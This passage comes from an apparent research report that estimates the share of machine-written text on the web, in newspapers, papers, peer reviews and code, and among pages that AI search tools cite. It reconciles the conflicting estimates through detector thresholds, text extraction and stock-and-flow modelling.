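The flow figures are less contradictory than they look, because some count sites and others count articles. A site with 26,000 machine-written posts counts once in the figures from He and Govindan and from Dolezal and colleagues, but up to 26,000 times in a count of articles. If machine-written sites publish more than others, the machine-written share of articles will be higher than the machine-written share of sites. He and Govindan's figure is also a lower bound.

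### Two results from the same detector

The gap between 10% and 33% is harder to explain. Both studies sample Common Crawl, run Open Pangram and count edited as well as fully generated text. Their methods differ in several other ways:

| | Bestvater and colleagues | Visokay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible pages | English pages, with no stated minimum length | Pages with at least 500 characters of main text |
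| Text given to the detector | The page's whole body text | Main text only, without menus and footers |
| Threshold | A score of 0.2, chosen to match Pangram 3.3 | Set to flag 1% of human texts in a test set |
| Flags on English pages from before ChatGPT | About 1% | 4.5% |
| Correction for detector errors | None | Yes |

Eligibility rules probably account for the largest part of the gap. Visokay and colleagues' filters exclude 42% of captured pages. If those pages contained no machine-written text, and if English pages passed the length test at the same rate, a 33% share of eligible pages would mean about 19% of all English pages. Any machine-written text on the excluded pages would raise that figure.

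Correcting for detection errors explains little of the gap between the two estimates. At the high sensitivity that the statistical model appears to use for English, the machine-written pages that Open Pangram misses roughly cancel out the human pages it wrongly flags, so the raw share would also be about a third. Correcting the Pew estimate with a false-positive rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 72% raises it only from 10% to about 13%. A higher sensitivity would leave it closer to 10%.

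The thresholds could matter more. Visokay and colleagues don't give the score that their English threshold corresponds to, so it is unclear whether they would flag a page that scores 0.15. But their version of the detector clearly flagged old pages more often than Pew's did. Their 4.5% rate for old pages gives too much weight to the most central sites, where false positives are more common. Reweighting it by the number of pages in each group lowers it to roughly 3%, still about three times the Pew rate. A lower threshold would flag more old pages and would also catch more lightly edited pages in recent snapshots.

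The text given to the detector may have a similar effect. The Pew researchers used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which usually keep menus, footers and other repeated material. A machine-written article surrounded by a few hundred words of older human-written text might well score lower than the same article alone. Neither study ran the detector on the same pages with and without this material, so the size of the effect is unknown.

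The studies may also define English pages differently. Bestvater and colleagues don't say whether their Pew sample includes pages with a second language. Adding bilingual pages would lower Visokay and colleagues' estimate from 33% to about 28%. But Open Pangram wrongly flagged 28.5% of old bilingual pages in Visokay and colleagues' study, and the Pew sample has only about 1% false positives overall. Either the Pew sample contains few bilingual pages, or the different threshold and text processing removed nearly all of those false positives.

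To reconcile their results with Pew's 10%, Visokay and colleagues calculate that the same detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if the main text were not extracted first. Pew's figure is below that range, although they write that the range brackets it, so 3 to 9 points remain unexplained. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because a random sample of 10,000 pages has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. Timing doesn't explain it either, because the flagged share of English pages rose by less than a point a month.

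The commercial detector's results support Pew's overall estimate but not its labels for individual pages. Bestvater and colleagues also ran Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 of their pages, and it flagged a similar share. The two detectors classified 96% of pages the same way, but much of that agreement would occur by chance because nearly all pages are human-written. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that each flagged about 5% and that they agreed on fewer than half of the pages that either one flagged.

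Visokay and colleagues ran the newer Pangram 4 on web pages from before 2022 but not on recent ones. Running it on a few thousand of their August 2026 pages, with and without menus and footers, would be a fairly cheap way to find out how much of the gap comes from the threshold and how much from the text. For now, it seems reasonable to estimate that 10% to 19% of all English pages are machine-written, and about a third of those with a substantial amount of text. The one-third estimate is more relevant to a model that reads long pages for their content.

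### Can a flat flow share fit a faster-growing stock share?

Graphite finds that the machine-written share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues find that the share of all pages has been growing faster since then. To see whether both can be true, suppose the web has N pages, n new pages appear each year, and d old pages disappear. Let f be the flow share and s the stock share. If the pages that disappear are typical of the web, the number of machine-written pages grows by n·f − d·s a year, and the total number of pages grows by n − d. The stock share then changes at the rate

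ds/dt = [(n·f − d·s) − s·(n − d)] / N = (n/N)·(f − s)

The deletions cancel out. Writing r for n/N, the turnover rate, gives

ds/dt = r(f − s)

The stock share moves toward the flow share, more slowly as the two get closer. With a flow share f of 50% and a turnover of 40% a year, a stock share of 16% would grow by 13.6 points a year, but a stock share of 33% would grow by only 6.8. The stock share can't overtake a constant flow share. Before the web could become 90% machine-written, as in one widely repeated forecast, the machine-written share of new pages would have to pass 90%, unless people rewrote old ones.

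Visokay and colleagues' figures for English-only pages allow a rough test. The machine-written share was 32.8% in August 2026, and their growth rates imply that it was 2.7% in February 2023 and 15.9% in January 2025. Graphite's 35.9% from late 2023 can stand in for the flow share in the earlier period, and 50% can stand in for it in the later one.

| | Feb 2023 – Jan 2025 | Jan 2025 – Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|
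| Flow share (f) | 36% | 50% |
| Average stock share (s) | 9% | 24% |
| Gap (f − s) | 27 points | 26 points |
| Growth per year | 6.7 points | 10.8 points |
| Turnover needed (r) | 25% | 42% |

The gap between the flow share and the stock share is nearly the same in both periods because the two shares rose by about the same amount. Some growth in the stock share after 2025 is therefore expected, even with a flat flow share. But at constant turnover, the stock share should have grown at about the same average rate in both periods, and instead that rate rose by 60%. Growth should also have slowed within the later period, since the gap shrank from 34 points to 17.

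The Pew data show no such slowdown. The flagged share of .com pages rose by 1.2 points between the first and second halves of 2025, and by another 2.7 points in 2026. That increase is much larger than sampling error would produce. It shows that the acceleration doesn't depend on Visokay and colleagues' statistical model, though it isn't fully independent evidence because it comes from the same archive and detector.

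Turnover may have risen, because language models make publishing easier. In a sample of sites from search results, He and Govindan compared how many new pages the Internet Archive captured per site before and after ChatGPT's release. The median mostly machine-written site had 2.3 times as many afterward, while the median other site had 0.7 times as many. But faster publishing by machine-written sites would also raise the machine-written share of new pages, so it can't easily explain why that share stayed flat among new articles. Common Crawl can also change the turnover in its snapshots by visiting different pages, even if nobody publishes more.

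People may also be using models to rewrite old pages, which raises the machine-written share of existing pages without adding new ones. If turnover had stayed at 25%, rewriting about 6% of human-written English pages each year would make up the difference. He and Govindan found 34,172 sites in their sample with at least four pages from before ChatGPT and four from after. On 14% of these sites, the newer pages scored as clearly more machine-like than the older ones. When the researchers shuffled the dates, only 1% of sites did. This shows that the writing on many established sites has changed, but the dates record when someone last modified a page, so they don't distinguish new pages from rewritten ones.

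Alternatively, other kinds of pages may be catching up with articles. Graphite leaves out product descriptions, business home pages and much else that Common Crawl collects. Suppose the flow share for all English pages averaged 20% in the earlier period and 42% in the later one. A constant turnover of about 62% a year would then match both growth rates. That turnover is high, but the example shows that a plateau for articles is compatible with faster growth across the web.

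The plateau may come from detection errors. According to Visokay and colleagues' summary of the method, Graphite corrects for human articles that the detector wrongly flags but not for machine-written articles that it misses. The series from He and Govindan also stops rising in 2025, and they suspect that newer models are evading their detector. At a turnover of 25%, the flow share would have to average about 67% in the later period to produce the observed growth. A detector that missed a quarter of machine-written articles would measure that share as about 50%.

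Errors could also exaggerate the acceleration. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate keep changing in a pilot, the stock share declined toward the end of the series. The recent growth rate therefore depends on their choice to let error rates change only once.

A direct measure of turnover would help choose between these explanations, because existing studies imply very different values. The earlier estimate that about a quarter of the Pew snapshot is newer than ChatGPT implies a turnover of 9% a year. Visokay and colleagues' growth rates, combined with Graphite's flow shares, imply 25% to 42%. The Pew-based estimate relies on dated pages, though, and turnover would be higher if new pages without dates contain less machine-written text. Researchers could measure turnover without a detector by taking a random sample of pages from one snapshot and looking up when each address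 first appeared in earlier snapshots or in the Internet Archive.

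## How much of other documents and code is machine-written?

Web samples contain few of the documents that people ask a model to summarize, judge or act on, such as research papers, job applications and complaints about a bank. Researchers have studied many of these separately, and their estimates run from about 5% of new Wikipedia articles to 89% of biomedical papers. Much of that range comes from differences in what they count. The Wikipedia figure covers articles that look machine-written as a whole, while the biomedical figure includes papers in which a model only polished a paragraph. The data also cover different periods, ending in 2024 for press releases and complaints and at the end of 2025 for papers and peer reviews.

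### Press releases, complaints and job applications

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied four kinds of document with the word-frequency method that compares a collection with known human and machine-written texts. Their figures are shares of text that a model wrote or substantially changed:

| Document | Share in 2023 | Last measurement |
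|---|---|---|
| Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | 15.3% (August) | 17.7% (August 2024) |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December) | 23.8% (September 2024) |
| Company press releases on PRNewswire | 16.4% (December) | About the same (September 2024) |
| Press releases by United Nations country teams | 10.1% (third quarter) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) |
| LinkedIn job postings by small firms | 6–10% (July) | Flat or slightly lower (October 2023) |

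Before ChatGPT, the method attributed 1.5% of complaint text and 2% to 3% of press-release text to models, so false positives explain little of the later shares. The share was only 3% to 4% among all LinkedIn postings, most of which come from larger firms.

In most of these series, the share jumped within a year of ChatGPT's release and then hardly moved. Liang and colleagues suggest that everyone inclined to use a model may already have been doing so, or that newer models may produce text that is harder to tell from human writing. The method is sensitive to differences between models. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, cite two studies that used it on computer-science abstracts from early 2024. Liang's group estimated 18% and the other study estimated 35%, probably because they used different models and prompts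 to produce the machine-written examples. Holzwarth and colleagues also find that use in biomedical papers kept rising steeply through 2025. The 2024 plateau is therefore weak evidence of how much of a press release or complaint is machine-written today.

AI use in job applications can be measured more directly. In April 2023 Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short-term remote work, gave some of its paying members a button that writes a cover letter for a given job. The site logs every click, so researchers needed no detector. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that 64.6% of eligible workers used the tool at least once in the following months, and that it helped write 16.8% of all cover letters in two large job categories. Workers sent most of those letters with little or no editing. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) gives a share of 14% in a different sample of 1.7 million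 applications from the same site. Both figures leave out letters pasted in from ChatGPT, so the full share was higher even in 2023.

The letters also became less useful to employers. Before the tool launched, workers whose letters closely matched the job description were more likely to hear back. That correlation fell by 52% afterward, and employers gave more weight to a worker's record on the site. A model that screens applicants by how well their letters fit the job would presumably have the same problem.

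### Newspapers and Wikipedia

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labeled 5.2% of them as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or 9.1% in total. The choice of detector may affect this total less than the earlier comparison with GPTZero suggests. If the two detectors' labels differed at the same rates across the whole collection as in that comparison, GPTZero would also flag roughly 9% of the articles, although Pangram would have labeled about a fifth of those as human.

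How much AI-written text a model encounters in newspapers depends heavily on the paper's size, the language and the type of article. The detector Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. It flagged 8% of articles in English and 31% of those in other languages, most of them Spanish. Machine translation of human-written articles seems unlikely to explain the language gap, because the detector's scores tended to fall when the researchers translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. Opinion pieces in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* were more than six times as likely to contain AI text as news stories in the same papers (4.5% against 0.7%), and the share of opinion pieces containing AI text has been rising since 2022.

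Labels would be little help in filtering out these articles, since only seven of 200 flagged articles checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

Wikipedia, an important reference work for many AI systems, appears to have a low share of machine-written text. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set two detectors, GPTZero and Binoculars, to flag 1% of older articles. The detectors then flagged over 5% of newly created English articles and lower shares of new German, French and Italian ones. The share across all of Wikipedia may be lower than the share among new articles, since so many articles date from before ChatGPT. That would fit the finding in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* of an impact of only about 1% in certain categories of article.

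Wikipedia's editors have since tightened their guideline, which had only prohibited using a model to generate a new article from scratch. The March 2026 version also bans model-generated content from existing articles, though editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

It is harder to say whether people comply. Wiki Education, which runs a program for students who edit Wikipedia, checks their contributions with the detector Pangram. Its report *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* says that Pangram flagged 178 of the 3,078 articles (5.8%) that participants had created since 2022. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), the flagged share of everything students added peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after staff began emailing students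 whose text had been flagged. Most of this text is in drafts, and staff remove it from live articles. The emails probably changed how students work, but they also gave students a reason to disguise machine-written text, and Wiki Education cannot count what Pangram misses.

### Research papers

Two studies of medical papers give very different estimates of how many contain AI-generated text. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, 2026) ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open*. They counted an article if the detector gave a probability above 50% that more than 10% of its text was AI-generated. The share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues examined 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that a model had helped write 19% of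 those from 2023, 52% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025, including 89% of those from December 2025.

Their method tightens the excess-vocabulary estimate f − h, the observed share of texts with a given word minus the share projected for human writing. In the earlier formula for the machine-assisted share α, the word's frequency in machine-assisted texts, a, can't exceed 1, and so

α ≥ (f − h) / (1 − h)

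In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with a projected 33% without language models. The 17-point excess is a lower bound on the share of machine-assisted abstracts. Dividing it by the 67% of abstracts projected not to contain the word gives a tighter bound of about 25% (0.17 / 0.67). The researchers then count papers that contain at least one word from a long list. Almost every machine-assisted paper does, so the resulting bound is close to the true share. In simulations, the method came within two points of the right answer.

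The method's weak point is that most human-written papers also contain at least one of the words. With the fixed list of 251 words that Holzwarth and colleagues use to compare countries, 83% of papers had at least one in 2022, and 95% did in 2025. Their estimate of 68% for 2025 on this list implies that about 84% of papers would have contained one without any help from models. If researchers had picked up enough of the vocabulary themselves to raise that share to 90%, the estimate would drop to (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50%. Holzwarth and colleagues consider such imitation slower and smaller than the effect of direct editing, and they cite a publisher's survey from mid-2025 in which over 70% of respondents said they used models for writing assistance. It seems fairly safe to say that a majority of recent biomedical papers have had some help from a model, but the exact figure of 89% is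 less certain.

Three differences could account for most of the gap between these estimates and the *JAMA Network Open* series:

- A single edited paragraph can be enough for the word-list method, while the detector looks for a substantial amount of AI text.
- Authors differ. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate is 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, ranging from 28% in the UK to 85% in South Korea. A journal with mostly American authors should have a lower share than the whole collection.
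- The detector misses a lot. Fifteen of the articles disclosed that a language model had helped with the writing, and it flagged six of them.

If the detector catches only 40% of assisted articles and wrongly flags 1% of the others, the corrected share for March 2025 is about 26%. Fifteen articles are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably, since it could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%, and Wolfrath and colleagues chose not to make this correction. Still, the correction shows that the two series may conflict less than they seem to.

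For a model's input, the share of papers matters less than the share of text. Holzwarth and colleagues also applied their method to random passages of 255 words, with these results for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
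| Full paper without abstract | 89% | 40% |

Of passages taken from anywhere in a paper, 40% show signs of a model's help. Averaging the figures for the four main parts, weighted by their typical length, gives about 49%. The two numbers should agree, and the lower one is probably an underestimate, because a short passage can easily contain none of the listed words. A model that reads a whole paper from late 2025 therefore sees signs of machine help in perhaps 40% to 50% of the passages, some of which a model only lightly edited. A research assistant that reads only abstracts sees these signs in around two-thirds of them.

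Estimates for other fields are lower, partly because they are older or use methods that undercount. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of 1.1 million papers and preprints, puts the share for September 2024 at 23% for computer-science abstracts and 9% for abstracts in the *Nature* group of journals. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) estimates that the share of assisted abstracts in that field rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025. It bases these figures on gaps in word frequency, a method that tends to underestimate the share.

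Word lists also go out of date. According to *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026), the word "crucial" appeared in 3.5% of the publisher MDPI's abstracts in 2022, 9.9% in 2024 and 7.9% in 2025. Over the same years, "enhance" rose from 3.2% to 8.9% and then 11.6%. Tracking only "crucial" would suggest that machine-assisted writing had started to decline.

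### Peer reviews

Researchers review one another's papers for conferences and journals, and editors may ask a model to summarize the reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and on imitations by a DeepSeek model, then ran it on reviews from later years. For ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, it flagged 0.1% of reviews in 2022, none in 2023, 7.3% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. For the journal *Nature Communications*, the share rose from 1.7% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025. The machine-written reviews in the training data were all fully generated by one model, so Shen and Wang expect the detector to miss many reviews that people wrote with some help from a model.

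Pangram Labs labelled all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classified 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) use these labels in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. The share is only one percentage point higher than the previous year's, but the two figures come from different detectors, so the small increase doesn't show that growth has stopped.

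It also depends on where a detector draws the line between writing and editing. *Sem-Detect* (2026), which introduces a rival detector, compares the two on reviews of about 600 of the papers:

| Label | Pangram Labs' detector | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| Refined by a model | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

Both detectors classify more than half of the reviews as machine-assisted (56% and 66%), but their estimates of how many were entirely machine-written differ by a factor of five. Nobody knows the true labels, so the widely repeated figure of a fifth for entirely machine-written reviews is less certain than the claim that most reviews had some machine help.

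Conference rules also affect these shares. In 2026, AAAI supplied a fully machine-written review alongside the human ones, while ICLR allows reviewers to use models. ICML let authors choose whether their reviewers could use a model, and it watermarked the PDFs to catch violations. It flagged about 1% of all reviews for breaking a no-AI rule that the reviewers had accepted. That figure is low partly because it excludes reviewers who were allowed to use a model, and probably also because the watermarks didn't catch every violation.

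### Three measures of AI-written code

Companies publish the highest figures for AI-written code. In 2026, Google said AI wrote 75% of its new code, and Anthropic said its Claude models had written over 80% of the code it merged in May. Both companies sell coding models, and outsiders can't check either number. The percentages don't show how much of the code programmers rewrote or how much was routine, such as tests. They also cover only new code, so the AI-written share of all the code in each company's repositories could be far lower.

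*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimates the machine-written share of public code with a classifier. The researchers took Python functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, had one language model describe each in English, and had a second write a new function from the description. They trained the classifier to tell the originals from the rewrites. Given one function of each kind, it scores the machine-written one higher about 96% of the time. They then ran it on 31 million functions that programmers had added or substantially changed between 2019 and 2024 on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

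By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of new Python functions by US programmers, compared with 24.3% in Germany, 21.6% in India and 11.7% in China. Programmers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 41% of their functions, while the most experienced used it for 28%. The version of this study published in *Science*, *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the US share at 29%. ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US* reports that the share was 5% in 2022.

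These estimates leave out private code and every language except Python. The Chinese figure may be off because many programmers there use a different site. Above all, the data end in 2024. Daniotti and colleagues noted that their 30% was close to the shares Microsoft and Google claimed for their own code. If Google still counts the same way, its share has since more than doubled, and the share in public code has probably grown a good deal too.

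A third approach counts only the work that AI agents openly submit. On GitHub, programmers propose changes through pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge or reject. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 repositories. The dataset runs to August 1, 2025, according to *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026). *AIDev* includes no total for human pull requests, so it can't show what share of pull requests came from agents.

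The count misses any agent that leaves no signature. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), the dataset identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels that their platforms add, and information attached to the changes. Code that a programmer copies from a chatbot and submits under their own name has none of these clues. Among the 33,596 pull requests to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), OpenAI's Codex accounts for 21,799 and Claude Code for only 459. Some of that gap may reflect how visibly each agent signs its work.

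*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a later study that builds on the dataset, identifies some agents by their branch names, such as those beginning with "codex/", which a programmer can easily change. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports an older search for files whose comments credit an AI tool. The search found 82,413 such files in February 2024, nearly 92% of which mentioned ChatGPT. The paper describes this count as probably a fraction of the real total.

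Less than 4% of the pull requests in the whole dataset went to projects with at least 100 stars. Most of the agents' visible work therefore goes into little-known repositories, which a sample of popular projects would miss.

### An agent's own code as input

A coding agent reads the repository it edits. If it writes a function and reopens the file after a failed test, it reads its own code within minutes. Once the team merges the change, any later session on the project can load it, possibly the same day. A model's weights often stay the same for months, so the model ends up reading its own earlier work and that of any other agents the team uses. Machine-written text on the web usually takes longer to reach a model, because a crawler has to find the page and a search engine has to return it.

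Agents also tend to work where the code is changing, so the machine-written share of the code they read can be higher than the machine-written share of the whole repository. As a hypothetical example, suppose a repository starts the year with 100,000 lines written by people, and the team adds 40,000 more, of which agents write 75%. If nobody deletes anything, 30,000 of the 140,000 lines, or 21%, are machine-written at the end of the year. But if half of the lines an agent reads are less than a year old, the machine-written share of what it reads is 0.5 × 0.75, or 37.5%.

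Compilers and tests reject some of a model's coding mistakes before they enter the repository, whereas prose such as a press release goes through no comparable check. Mistakes that the tests don't cover can spread, because agents usually try to follow the conventions of the code around them. An agent that once wrote a clumsy helper function may later treat it as the project's standard.

Repositories also record who changed each line and when. If agents always signed their changes, a team could measure its agents' exposure to machine-written content without a detector. These records would cover prose too, since about 12% of the agents' pull requests to the better-known projects are for documentation.

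Agents also encounter other agents' code when they review it. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has already overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. The study had agents review 465 pull requests and related the number of tokens they used to the health of the code, or roughly how easy it is to maintain. All 465 came from agents, so the results can't show whether reviewers do better or worse on human-written code. Testing that directly would require human and machine versions of code that does the same job. Daniotti and colleagues made such pairs to train their classifier, but only for single functions, and an agent's difficulties may not appear until it works across a whole repository.

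## How much machine-written text reaches AI systems through search?

A model with a search tool reads only a handful of the web's billions of pages, so the machine-written share of what it reads may differ from the share on the web as a whole. Estimates so far put the web-wide share at 10% to 19% of all English pages, or about a third of those with a substantial amount of text. Audits of the pages that AI systems cite have found shares from 7% to 43%, a range apparently explained by the different kinds of questions the researchers asked. One company reports 88%, but it counts any page with AI assistance.

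### From the web to the context

A page has to get through several steps before a model reads it and a user sees it as a source:

- **Index.** A crawler must have fetched the page, and the search company must have kept it. Companies leave out much of what they consider spam.
- **Retrieval.** A fast program, the retriever, picks out candidates for a given query. A traditional method, BM25, scores pages by the words they share with the query. A dense retriever turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers and looks for passages whose numbers are close to the query's.
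- **Ranking.** A slower program, sometimes a language model, puts the candidates in order.
- **Selection.** The software places the top pages, or excerpts from them, in the model's context.
- **Citation.** The model writes an answer and links to some of what it read.

Suppose a machine-written page is k times as likely as a human-written page to get through one of these steps. If the machine-written share is s before the step, then afterward it is

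s′ = k·s / (k·s + 1 − s)

This is the same as multiplying the odds, s / (1 − s), by k, so the k values of several steps multiply together. In an imaginary web that is 20% machine-written, the odds are 1 to 4. If the index keeps machine-written pages half as often as others (k = 0.5) and the ranker passes them twice as often (k = 2), the effects cancel and 20% of the pages that reach the model are machine-written. If both steps had k = 2, the share would be 50%.

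Outsiders can rarely see what enters a model's context, so most audits count cited pages instead. The share of machine-written text among cited pages can be higher or lower than its share of everything the model read.

### Pages cited by four chatbots

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their public websites. The 257 questions about health and 175 about politics came from a collection of real queries to search-enabled chatbots. The 280 about the environment came from a climate chatbot whose users were mostly in France. All the questions were in English, and the researchers dropped those that focused on countries other than the United States.

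The four systems cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos extracted text from 73% of them, and the commercial detector Pangram labeled 16% of those as AI-generated. This is probably an underestimate. When they tested Pangram on 105 recent articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31%. If it misses AI-generated cited pages at the same rate and flags almost no human-written ones, the corrected share is about 23%. That would be too high if people wrote some of the 105 articles, which the researchers couldn't rule out.

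The systems differ a good deal:

| System | Pages cited per answer | AI-generated share | Share of citations going to its 25 most-cited domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 8.4 | 27.8% | 15.6% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 14.7% | 27.9% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 9.4% | 31.6% |
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 7.3% | 29.9% |

ChatGPT's share is a percentage of all the pages it cited, including those the researchers couldn't read. If 73% of the pages it cited were readable, as in the whole collection, the share among readable pages would be about 10%.

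Of the four systems, Copilot relies least on a core of frequently cited domains and has by far the highest AI-generated share. Four systems are too few to establish a pattern, but the other data also suggest that AI-generated pages come mostly from less-cited domains. Across all four, the 25 most-cited domains received 24% of citations but accounted for 3% of the AI-generated pages. Pangram flagged 15 of 1,180 Wikipedia pages, compared with all 62 pages from the environmental site iere.org. Two-thirds of the domains with any AI-generated page had exactly one. On the web as a whole, the least central sites likewise have the highest machine-written share. Well-known sites can also have a high share, however, and Pangram flagged 35 of 78 pages from the *Times of India*.

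By topic, AI-generated pages made up 16.3% of sources for health questions, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe the environment as the topic with the most AI-generated sources, which is true by number of pages, though health had a higher share. These percentages are useful for comparing topics, but they aren't comparable with the overall 16% because their totals include unreadable pages. They also seem to count some AI-generated pages more than once, since the topic counts add up to 3,633 while the overall figure is based on 3,056 different pages.

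### ChatGPT at 7% and at 43%

Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, arrive at a much higher figure for ChatGPT. Their main subject is how answers lose variety when a model keeps retrieving its own writing, but they also checked the real pages that ChatGPT cited for about 1,000 questions. They used the detector GPTZero and counted a page if it came out as either AI or a mixture of AI and human writing:

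| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity questions | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Editorial questions | 20.6% | 27.5% |
| All | 38.9% | 42.7% |

Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Editorial questions are more general, such as how to improve one's personal branding. The machine-written share of cited pages rose by 4.7 points for entity questions and 6.9 for editorial questions, but by only 3.8 overall. The overall rise can be smaller than both because the mix of cited pages changed. The totals imply that editorial questions, whose pages are less often machine-written, supplied about 11% of the cited pages in January and 17% in June. With January's mix, the overall rise would have been about 5 points.

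The gap between the 7% in one audit and the 43% in the other probably doesn't come from the detectors, since Pangram flagged 72 of the 105 articles from known AI sites and GPTZero flagged 73. Adjusting the 7% for unreadable pages and for Pangram's misses raises it to about 15%, which isn't far below the 20.6% for editorial questions in January. Most of the remaining gap is between editorial and entity questions. According to Druck and Smith, marketers target entity questions in particular. A company that sells running shoes has a reason to publish many pages about the best running shoes, while few companies have a comparable reason to write about the US ambassador to Israel.

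Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing agency behind the estimate that half of new articles are AI-generated, and took many of their questions from Graphite's tool for tracking prompts. An earlier Graphite study found a lower share. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that 18% of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated, as were 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search. Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025 and turned 100 terms from each of ten categories into questions for the chatbots. It kept only articles and lists in English. The two studies were about half a year apart and used different questions, detectors and kinds of page, so the difference between 18% and 39% can't be read as growth.

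### AI Overviews in Google Search

Google shows AI Overviews, short machine-written summaries with links, above many of its search results. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examined these summaries on topics such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. The summaries cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones, even at the same position in the search results, and the difference was largest near the top.

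Most of that difference came from citations to pages that were not among the retrieved results. The extra machine-written text therefore seems to come mainly from a wider search, and less from the summarizing model picking machine-written pages out of an ordinary list of results. Google splits a query into several related ones, a technique known as query fan-out, and draws on the results for all of them. Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, found that the share of cited pages that came from the original results fell from about 76% in July 2025 to about 38% in a later count. Narrow sub-queries may well lead to less prominent sites, where machine-written text is more common, but this explanation is a guess.

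The 88% figure comes from Ahrefs' *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing*, which classifies 87.8% of cited pages as at least AI-assisted. That standard would include a human article with a few machine-edited sentences. Ahrefs also found almost no correlation (0.017) between how much AI content a page has and its position among the citations, which the company takes as a sign that Google neither rewards nor penalizes AI content when choosing sources. But the calculation included only pages that had already been chosen, so it can't show whether AI content affects a page's chance of being cited.

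### Sites in Bing's results

He and Govindan ran their site classifier on search results as well as on Common Crawl. Between February and August 2025, they searched Bing for the titles of 10,000 random articles from the how-to site wikiHow and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites with enough suitable pages to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written.

Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median rank of 12 compared with 11, and returned them about as often (6.1 links per site against 6.0). In the formula, k is therefore close to 1 for ranking within the top 20. The comparison leaves out machine-written sites that Bing had already dropped from its index or ranked below 20th, so k for the whole process could be much lower.

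For 43.8% of the queries, at least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site, and for 63.5% at least one of the top 20 did. A rough calculation from the number of links gives nearly 80% for the top 20 if such sites were spread evenly over the queries, so they cluster on some questions. A model that looks up many how-to topics may read almost no machine-written pages on some and mostly machine-written pages on others.

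Two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive before 2023, so ignoring new domains would miss most of them. About a third of these older sites had previously been unused or dormant. CGS.org, for example, belonged in the 1990s to a nonprofit that studied government, and the site later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Most of the rest had been active, and on those with enough pages to compare, the detector flagged 5.4% of pages from before ChatGPT and 65.3% of later ones.

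### Source bias in retrievers

All these audits compare pages that differ in content as well as authorship. To isolate authorship, Sunhao Dai and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then put both versions in one collection and tested retrievers on it. The retrievers tended to rank the machine-written version higher, a tendency Dai and colleagues called source bias.

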